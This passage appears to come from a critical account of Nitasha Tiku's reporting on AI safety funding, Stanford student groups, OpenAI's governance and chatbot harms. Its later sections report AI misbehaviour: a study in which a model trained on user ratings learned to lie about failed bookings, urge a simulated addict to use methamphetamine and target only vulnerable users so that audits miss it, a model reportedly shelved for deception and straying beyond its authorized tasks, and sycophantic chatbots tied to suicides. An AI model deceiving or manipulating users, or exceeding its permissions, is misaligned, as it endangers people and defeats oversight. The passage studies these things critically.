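The guide is useful because it separates people whom newspapers often lumped together. Yudkowsky thought the effort to make AI obey its programmers was likely to fail, but others working on it did not necessarily agree. Tiku also noticed how much the groups overlapped. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was racing to build AGI, yet he wrote that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for speeding up its arrival, credit that Yudkowsky presumably did not want.

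Much of the guide is about money. Open Philanthropy gave Yudkowsky's institute about $14.8 million between 2016 and 2020, and the investor Peter Thiel gave it $1.6 million. When Tiku cited a survey in which the median machine learning researcher saw a 10 percent chance that humans would lose control of AI and be wiped out, she added that the group behind it had support from four EA-affiliated organizations. That support is relevant to readers, but it does not show that the researchers answered dishonestly or that the survey was badly designed.

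Tiku did not examine the ethicists' funding in the same way. Under the heading about who was behind them, she listed scholars, some of them underfunded, but no donors. She called Gebru's disputed paper "farsighted", while the guide's introduction described the factions as "strange but influential subcultures" and one of them as a "sect". She may have been right about the paper, but naming the funders of only some groups makes it easier to portray those groups as their funders' creations.

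Other writers divided the AI debate differently. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023), from Schneier on Security, identified only three groups. Justen's later *A guide to the AI tribes* noted that the populist Steve Bannon and the progressive senator Elizabeth Warren had ended up on the same side of an AI bill. Justen also disclosed that his employer, a center for AI journalism, receives money from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Tiku's interest in who funds the debate therefore also applies to some of the journalism about it.

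### Stanford and the student groups

Tiku's longest article on the AI safety movement, "How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse", appeared on July 5, 2023, and the Anchorage Daily News reprinted it. The article centers on Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who had studied nuclear war and climate change for decades and called himself "an apocalypse guy".

In 2018 Edwards and Steve Luby, a professor of medicine, began developing a class for first-year students on preventing human extinction. It covered pandemics, extreme climate change, nuclear winter and advanced AI. Edwards expected students to worry about AI-powered surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons. Some worried more that AI could become as intelligent as humans and destroy humanity.

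Gabriel Mukobi was one of the students who took that possibility seriously. He had been interested in animal welfare and at first found it hard to believe that AI could cause human extinction. He changed his mind after joining Stanford's EA club and watching AI improve. In 2022 he founded Stanford AI Alignment, a student group that ran discussion courses. By the time the article was published, 100 students had completed them.

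Some of Tiku's most revealing evidence comes from Mukobi's plan for the group, in which he wrote that it would "prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" because some people considered the field disreputable. Edwards had noticed that authors in the movement revised their work in response to comments on online forums, and he worried that this bypassed expert review. He called it "a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out". Mukobi's plan to avoid outreach to those professors supports Edwards's concern, at least for this group.

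Tiku reported that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars building a "pipeline of talent" to work against rogue AI. It had given Luby and Edwards more than $1.5 million to launch the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative, which funds student research and sponsors a student group. A new fellowship paid undergraduate organizers up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 toward health insurance and up to $100,000 a year for their groups' expenses.

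The half billion is close to the sum of two figures in the FTX article, $255.8 million for AI risk and $234 million for EA growth, which total $489.8 million. Aaron Gertler of Open Philanthropy gave a similar explanation in the comments on *Washington Post article about EA university groups* (Lizka, 2023), an Effective Altruism Forum thread. He said the figure was accurate for eight years of AI spending if one counted EA and existential risk work as partly about AI.

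Gertler added that less than 5 percent of the money had gone to student courses and groups. That is under $25 million, so "pipeline of talent" is a misleading description of the whole sum. Tiku's sentence also lists think tanks, prizes and research funding, but the surrounding paragraphs are about recruiting students, and many readers would have assumed that the half billion was spent on that.

The fellowship figures are accurate as maximums. Gertler said $80,000 was for someone working full time in an expensive city during a year away from college, and that most grants were much lower. He gave one American organizer's costs as a typical group budget, about $7,500 a year for food, books, software and a retreat. Open Philanthropy chose that example, but groups spending several times as much would still be far below $100,000. Gertler also thanked Tiku for letting Open Philanthropy respond to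 a number of points before publication.

Other EA writers disagreed about the tone. Nathan Young thought the article was "within tolerance" and pretty supportive. Jeff Kaufman placed it about 40 percent of the way from unsupportive to supportive and suspected that its main purpose was to promote controversy. He objected to words such as "enthralled". He also objected that the article mentioned that Karnofsky's wife and brother-in-law had co-founded Anthropic when discussing a blog post Karnofsky wrote before the company existed. James Herbert asked ChatGPT to judge the article's attitude, and its answer quoted the phrase "extremely improbable scenario", which does not appear in the reprint.

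Kaufman mainly objected to Tiku's description of the students' concern as "a purely hypothetical risk". He said autonomous weapons were purely hypothetical too. His point is weaker than it looks, because the other two dangers on Edwards's list, surveillance and misinformation, already existed. But Tiku did not put the phrase in quotation marks or attribute it to anyone. It appears in a sentence about what Edwards discovered, so it could be Edwards's opinion or Tiku's. The same is true of "dorm-room musings accepted at face value".

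In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) also objected to the article, calling it dismissive, although his main target was an editorial in the journal Nature. He argued that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. By this reasoning, a danger shouldn't be ignored just because it is hypothetical. Price estimated that commercial aviation has about one serious accident in ten million flights, and he treated that rate as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk of extinction.

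Price considered the obvious objection that if tiny probabilities matter so much, anyone could demand action by imagining a big enough catastrophe. He answered that this did not apply to AI, because experts' estimates were far from tiny. His principle is a good reason to study the risk, but it does not settle how much to spend or whether it is sensible to start by paying undergraduates to recruit their friends.

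Tiku treated the students more kindly in her choice of sources than in her wording. She gave Mukobi more space than any critic, and he comes across as patient and able to laugh at himself. Luby, who had already rearranged his lessons to help students see imminent risks from AI, said that nobody had to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have real concerns. Edwards said too many people were involved for AI to take over enough computers to end humanity, but even he had decided after ChatGPT that there should be room to think about AI safety. The article ends with him describing a new alignment course that would be "a regular Stanford class".

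### Present harms and extinction

Gebru, who had become a leading critic of the AI safety movement after Google forced her out, told Tiku that "the conversation is just hijacked." She and other ethicists said the movement drew attention away from existing harms, such as racist algorithms that decide who gets a mortgage, and drowned out calls to fix them.

Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, agreed that these harms deserved a robust response. He said that his organization had funded work others neglected, and that these harms and the larger dangers both came from AI that does not behave as its programmers intended. That explanation is only half right. A biased mortgage program may be a mistake, but a company that trains a model on artists' work without paying them does so on purpose, and better alignment would not help the artists.

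Researchers have tested the simplest version of the distraction charge, that reading about catastrophic AI risk makes people less concerned about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, others read about its immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which remained the greater worry. In the second experiment, ratings of how serious those harms would be fell by 0.42 on a ten-point scale, but the larger third experiment did not reproduce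 this.

Reading about extinction does not seem to make people forget about bias. Gebru's complaint, however, was about whose warnings get attention and lead to action. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, accepts the experimental result but says it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' agendas. The experiment could not answer that question because it only showed people a few headlines in a survey.

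The evidence about institutions is weaker. Tiku's guide reported that Microsoft, Twitch and Twitter were laying off AI ethics staff during the boom, but also that Gebru had addressed the European Parliament. Neither fact shows that fear of extinction took anything away from the ethicists. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge of money and interest in AI, but accepts that technology executives who resist regulation and ask to regulate themselves could distract from present harms.

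Not all groups on the ethicists' side reject long-term risks. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes them seriously but objects to making AGI the only concern. Experts' worries are also more mixed than a two-camp debate would suggest. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers asked 272 experts to pick their three greatest concerns for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, followed by the centralization of power (23.5 percent), disinformation (22.1 percent) and dangerous capabilities (21.6 percent).

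The phrase "purely hypothetical" has held up less well than the rest of Tiku's article. In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company had confirmed the decision. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that month that the model had shown more deception and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. These problems are far from human extinction, which remains hypothetical. But AI that does not do what its makers intend, the problem Mukobi's students were meeting to discuss in 2023, had become a reason for the best-known AI company to cancel a product.

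## OpenAI, chatbots and the end of the Post job

### The complaints about Sam Altman

In 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days. The day after the firing, *Sam Altman’s ouster at OpenAI exposes growing rift in AI industry* (De Vynck, Tiku and Verma, 2023) described a dispute about the company's purpose. Altman was trying to make OpenAI the leading AI business, which some employees thought betrayed its mission.

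In December 2023 Tiku reported a different cause, Altman's treatment of people. Slashdot's *Before Sam Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Leaders Were Warned of Abusive Behavior* preserves long extracts from her report. That fall a few senior leaders had told the board that Altman was psychologically abusive, set employees against each other and created "pockets of chaos and delays". Several directors already believed he had lied to them while trying to remove Helen Toner, a director who had published a paper criticizing OpenAI. Other employees said they feared retaliation. The complaints were a major factor in the firing on November 17, along with the directors' sense that they could not oversee him.

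Tiku attributed this to two anonymous people familiar with the board's thinking, so the article is better evidence of what the directors had heard and believed than of what Altman had done. The directors themselves did not describe his behavior as abusive. More than 95 percent of the staff had signed a letter demanding Altman's return, which suggests he was not widely hated, but Tiku noted that people identified as employees had described intense pressure to sign.

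In March 2024, OpenAI gave its fullest answer to questions about Altman's firing by publishing a summary of a law firm's review, but it did not release the full report. The board concluded that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and he rejoined the board.

Since then, several of the people involved have spoken under their own names. Toner accused Altman of repeated dishonesty in an interview that Fortune (2024) covered that May. Others testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused Altman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable purpose. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and former board member, confirmed writing a memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of "pitting his execs against one another". Mira Murati, the former technology chief, testified that Altman said opposite things to different people and was "creating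 chaos", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that Toner testified there had been "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. Altman rejected the witnesses' claims that he was dishonest. Sutskever said he had later backed Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

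The main points of Tiku's account match this testimony, down to the word "chaos". The testimony may not be independent confirmation, because the people who testified may have been her sources, or close to them. Sutskever's memo is the best support, since he wrote it before the firing and before any reporter asked. But the board may have done more than receive complaints from staff, since Sutskever said that one or more of the independent directors had asked him to collect screenshots as evidence. The harshest claim, psychological abuse, does not appear in these accounts of the testimony.

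### The voice called Sky

Tiku's next major OpenAI story helped the company. In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a more lifelike voice for ChatGPT, and many listeners thought that one of the options, Sky, sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI assistant in the 2013 film *Her*. Altman had posted the single word "her" about the demonstration. Johansson said that Altman had asked to license her voice and that OpenAI had copied it after she refused.

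Within days, Tiku reported that OpenAI had hired another actor for Sky months before Altman contacted Johansson. The Spokesman-Review reprinted the article, which credits Pranshu Verma as a contributor, under the title *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*. OpenAI's casting flier asked for nonunion actors who sounded between 25 and 45 and had "warm, engaging (and) charismatic" voices, but did not ask for a Johansson imitator. The actor's agent, who withheld her name to protect her client, said OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or the film. The Post listened to brief recordings of the actor's first voice test and found her natural voice identical to Sky's.

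Joanne Jang, who led work on model behavior at OpenAI, told Tiku that Murati alone had made the final decisions about the voices. Altman had been on a world tour during much of the casting. In a statement to Fortune (2024), Altman said Sky was never intended to resemble Johansson and apologized to her for not communicating better. OpenAI had already stopped offering the voice.

The recordings are the strongest evidence because they make it very unlikely that OpenAI built Sky from Johansson's films. The rest came from people with an interest in the outcome. OpenAI chose which documents to share, and the agent relayed what her client remembered. None of the evidence rules out that someone at OpenAI picked this actor from the auditions because she reminded them of the film.

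That possibility matters legally. Mitch Glazier, the head of the recording industry's trade association, thought Johansson might have a strong case and compared it to the one the singer Bette Midler won against Ford in the 1980s. Ford had hired an impersonator after Midler declined to sing in its advertisements, and using someone else's voice did not protect the company. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, said a jury would probably have to decide whether people could identify Sky as Johansson. He also thought Altman would have to explain why he had contacted her again two days before the demonstration. Because Tiku included these lawyers' views, readers could see that the headline settled less than it seemed to. In *'Sky' Speaks!*, the technology writer Siegler thought Tiku had "gotten the goods", but added that the documents made OpenAI's case "for now".

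According to the story, Jang had expected users to ask ChatGPT to be their girlfriend and wanted it to refuse kindly. A film director hired by OpenAI helped write the reply, in which ChatGPT called itself "a cheerleader not a participant" in romance.

### Safety tests and staff agreements

The model behind that demonstration was GPT-4o. On July 12, 2024, Verma and colleagues reported in the Post that OpenAI had hurried the model's safety tests. The Sun Journal reprinted the article. A year earlier, OpenAI had promised the White House to test new models rigorously. It had also set up a "preparedness" team to check for catastrophic risks, which it defined as those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. GPT-4o was the first big chance to apply the new procedure.

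Three anonymous people said some members of the safety team felt pressure to finish testing in time for a May launch. Testers squeezed the evaluations into a week, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" but recognized that the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team, speaking anonymously for OpenAI, said the team had rehearsed for weeks and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. If the tests had turned up something alarming, he said, OpenAI would have launched an earlier version that the team had already checked. He said a week was enough but was "not the best way to do it", and that the company was rethinking its approach.

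The two sides agree on most of the facts. Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and the article identifies no dangerous ability that the tests missed. The story is valuable because it shows how easily a launch date could put pressure on a voluntary promise that nobody outside the company was enforcing.

The next day Verma, Cat Zakrzewski and Tiku reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's staff agreements. eDiscovery Today (2024) lists all three in the byline. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) cited a seven-page letter to the SEC's chairman as evidence. The letter alleged that the agreements made employees give up their right to whistleblower compensation and get the company's consent before telling federal authorities anything. It also said OpenAI's ban on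 disparaging the company made no exception for reporting securities violations. One whistleblower said the contracts sent the message that "we don't want" employees talking to regulators.

Hannah Wong, a spokesperson for OpenAI, replied that the company's policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures, and that it had already removed nondisparagement terms from its departure process. That change applied to departing employees, but the complaint also covered agreements with current staff. The reporters could not establish whether the SEC had opened an investigation. The headline presented "illegally" as the whistleblowers' allegation, which no regulator had endorsed.

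The Post had gotten the letter from the office of Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa. The Associated Press also got a copy there, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, which credited the Post with reporting on the letter first. On August 1, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman asking for the revised agreements, records of employees' requests to speak to federal authorities, and details of any SEC investigations. He gave OpenAI two weeks to answer.

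Grassley cited both Post articles in support, but misread the first and made it sound harsher than it was. He wrote that it quoted multiple employees admitting that OpenAI had "squeezed" and "skirted" safety protocols. Both words came from an OpenAI representative, who used "squeezed" about the timing and said, "I definitely don't think we skirted on [the tests]." Grassley also wrote that the rushed launch had prompted employees to speak out in an open letter that June. The article mentions the letter but doesn't say what caused it.

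### People harmed while using chatbots

Tiku first wrote about the pull of a convincing chatbot in 2022, when she reported Blake Lemoine's belief that LaMDA was sentient. Two of LaMDA's developers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left Google to found Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters. In October 2024, a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its characters. That December, Tiku examined the AI companion business in "AI friendships claim to cure loneliness. Some are ending in suicide."

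The headline has the same problem as the one about Bankman-Fried, because it comes close to naming a cause. Lonely and distressed people are more likely to seek out an artificial friend, so a death after heavy use does not by itself show that the chatbot contributed. The messages the chatbot sent that person are better evidence. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, without a court ruling on the cause.

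Tiku's May 31, 2025 article, "Your chatbot friend might be messing with your mind", explained how a chatbot could become harmful without anyone intending it. A company can ask users to rate replies, then train the model to produce more of the kind they rate highly. The ratings record how users felt about a reply at that moment, but not whether the advice was true or how things turned out. A model trained this way learns to win approval, which is often easiest to do by telling people what they want to hear.

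She illustrated this with an experiment by Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues, published in 2024 as *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small version of Meta's freely available language model, Llama, which Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the conversations, which included therapy-style chats, ticket bookings, advice about risky habits and questions about politics. In each round, the researchers trained the model toward its best-rated conversations and away from its worst-rated ones.

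The model reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. In the booking task, it told simulated users that a reservation had succeeded when the system had returned an error, because they rated it before they could find out. In the therapy setting, it encouraged a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through a week at work.

In the most worrying result, only 2 percent of the simulated users were open to manipulation, and the model learned to recognize them from the details it was given about each user. It gave them harmful replies while treating everyone else properly, so a company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the problem. Adding ordinary safety training and using another model to filter out bad replies helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the model learned subtler forms of manipulation.

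The experiment shows that training on approval can produce this behavior, but not how often it happens in commercial products. The users were simulated, the model was small, and it was trained mainly to win their approval, whereas companies combine several training signals. But OpenAI had just provided a real example in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. It later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

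Researchers call this tendency "sycophancy", a word Tiku has described in public posts as a misnomer. The word suggests mere flattery, which is a poor description of urging an addict to take drugs.

In December 2025 Tiku reconstructed the conversations that Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, had with ChatGPT in the months before he died by suicide that April. His parents had sued OpenAI and Altman in August, accusing ChatGPT of encouraging his suicidal thoughts and discouraging him from confiding in his family. Their lawyers also counted 74 times that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help.

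OpenAI used the same fact in its defense. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, it said that ChatGPT had directed Raine more than 100 times to seek help, that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that he had broken the terms of use by getting around its safeguards. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. The court had not ruled on these arguments when Tiku's article appeared.

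The two counts differ, but both sides agree that ChatGPT gave the advice repeatedly. They disagree about what else it wrote, and about whether a program that has recommended a crisis line dozens of times should carry on the conversation as before. A person who repeated that advice so often would normally get someone else involved. OpenAI had acknowledged on the day the family sued that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and it introduced parental controls the following month.

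Raine had been using GPT-4o, and his parents' lawsuit also accused OpenAI of compressing the model's safety tests into one week, as the Post had reported in July 2024. But the preparedness tests checked for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, so more time for them might have made no difference to how ChatGPT treated a distressed teenager over several months.

### The layoffs of February 2026

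The Post laid off Tiku less than six weeks after the article on Raine, as Roush reported on February 4, 2026. That day, Matt Murray, the paper's executive editor, told staff on a call that cuts would affect every department. He called them a "strategic reset", according to CJR's *A Dismantling of the Washington Post* (2026). The paper closed its sports department and books section and reduced its foreign coverage. Politics and government would remain the largest part of its news operation.

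Early reports put the cuts at a third of the workforce, the figure CBS News gave in *Washington Post begins sweeping layoffs as it sharply scales back news coverage*. Newsroom losses were heavier, and by February 16 CJR (2026) put them at nearly half.

The team covering technology, science, health and business shrank from 80 people to 33, according to a count by the technology reporter Drew Harwell in *The Washington Post is retreating from Silicon Valley when it matters most*. The technology desk alone lost 14 people, including some who covered AI and internet culture, and the San Francisco bureau became "a shell". The Post also laid off Caroline O'Donovan, who covered Amazon, founded by the paper's owner, Jeff Bezos.

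Nothing in these accounts shows that Bezos singled out reporters who wrote about his industry, and sports and foreign news fared at least as badly. Staff blamed him for the paper's finances. More than 250,000 readers had canceled their subscriptions after he stopped the editorial board from endorsing Kamala Harris in 2024. One employee also told CJR that AI summaries were greatly reducing traffic to all publications, and that the Post had responded with failed AI products.

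Within weeks of the layoffs, Post editors began asking some of the roughly 350 people who had lost their jobs to come back temporarily, on what their union called a "delayed layoff". So many others had resigned after the cuts that the newsroom had more vacancies than it expected. CJR's *The Post Tries to Regroup* (2026) listed Tiku among the reporters who appeared to have returned, judging by the Post's coverage, though the paper had not announced any names. The arrangement ran through July. The Post did not promise permanent jobs, and severance pay would start in September for anyone who did not get one.
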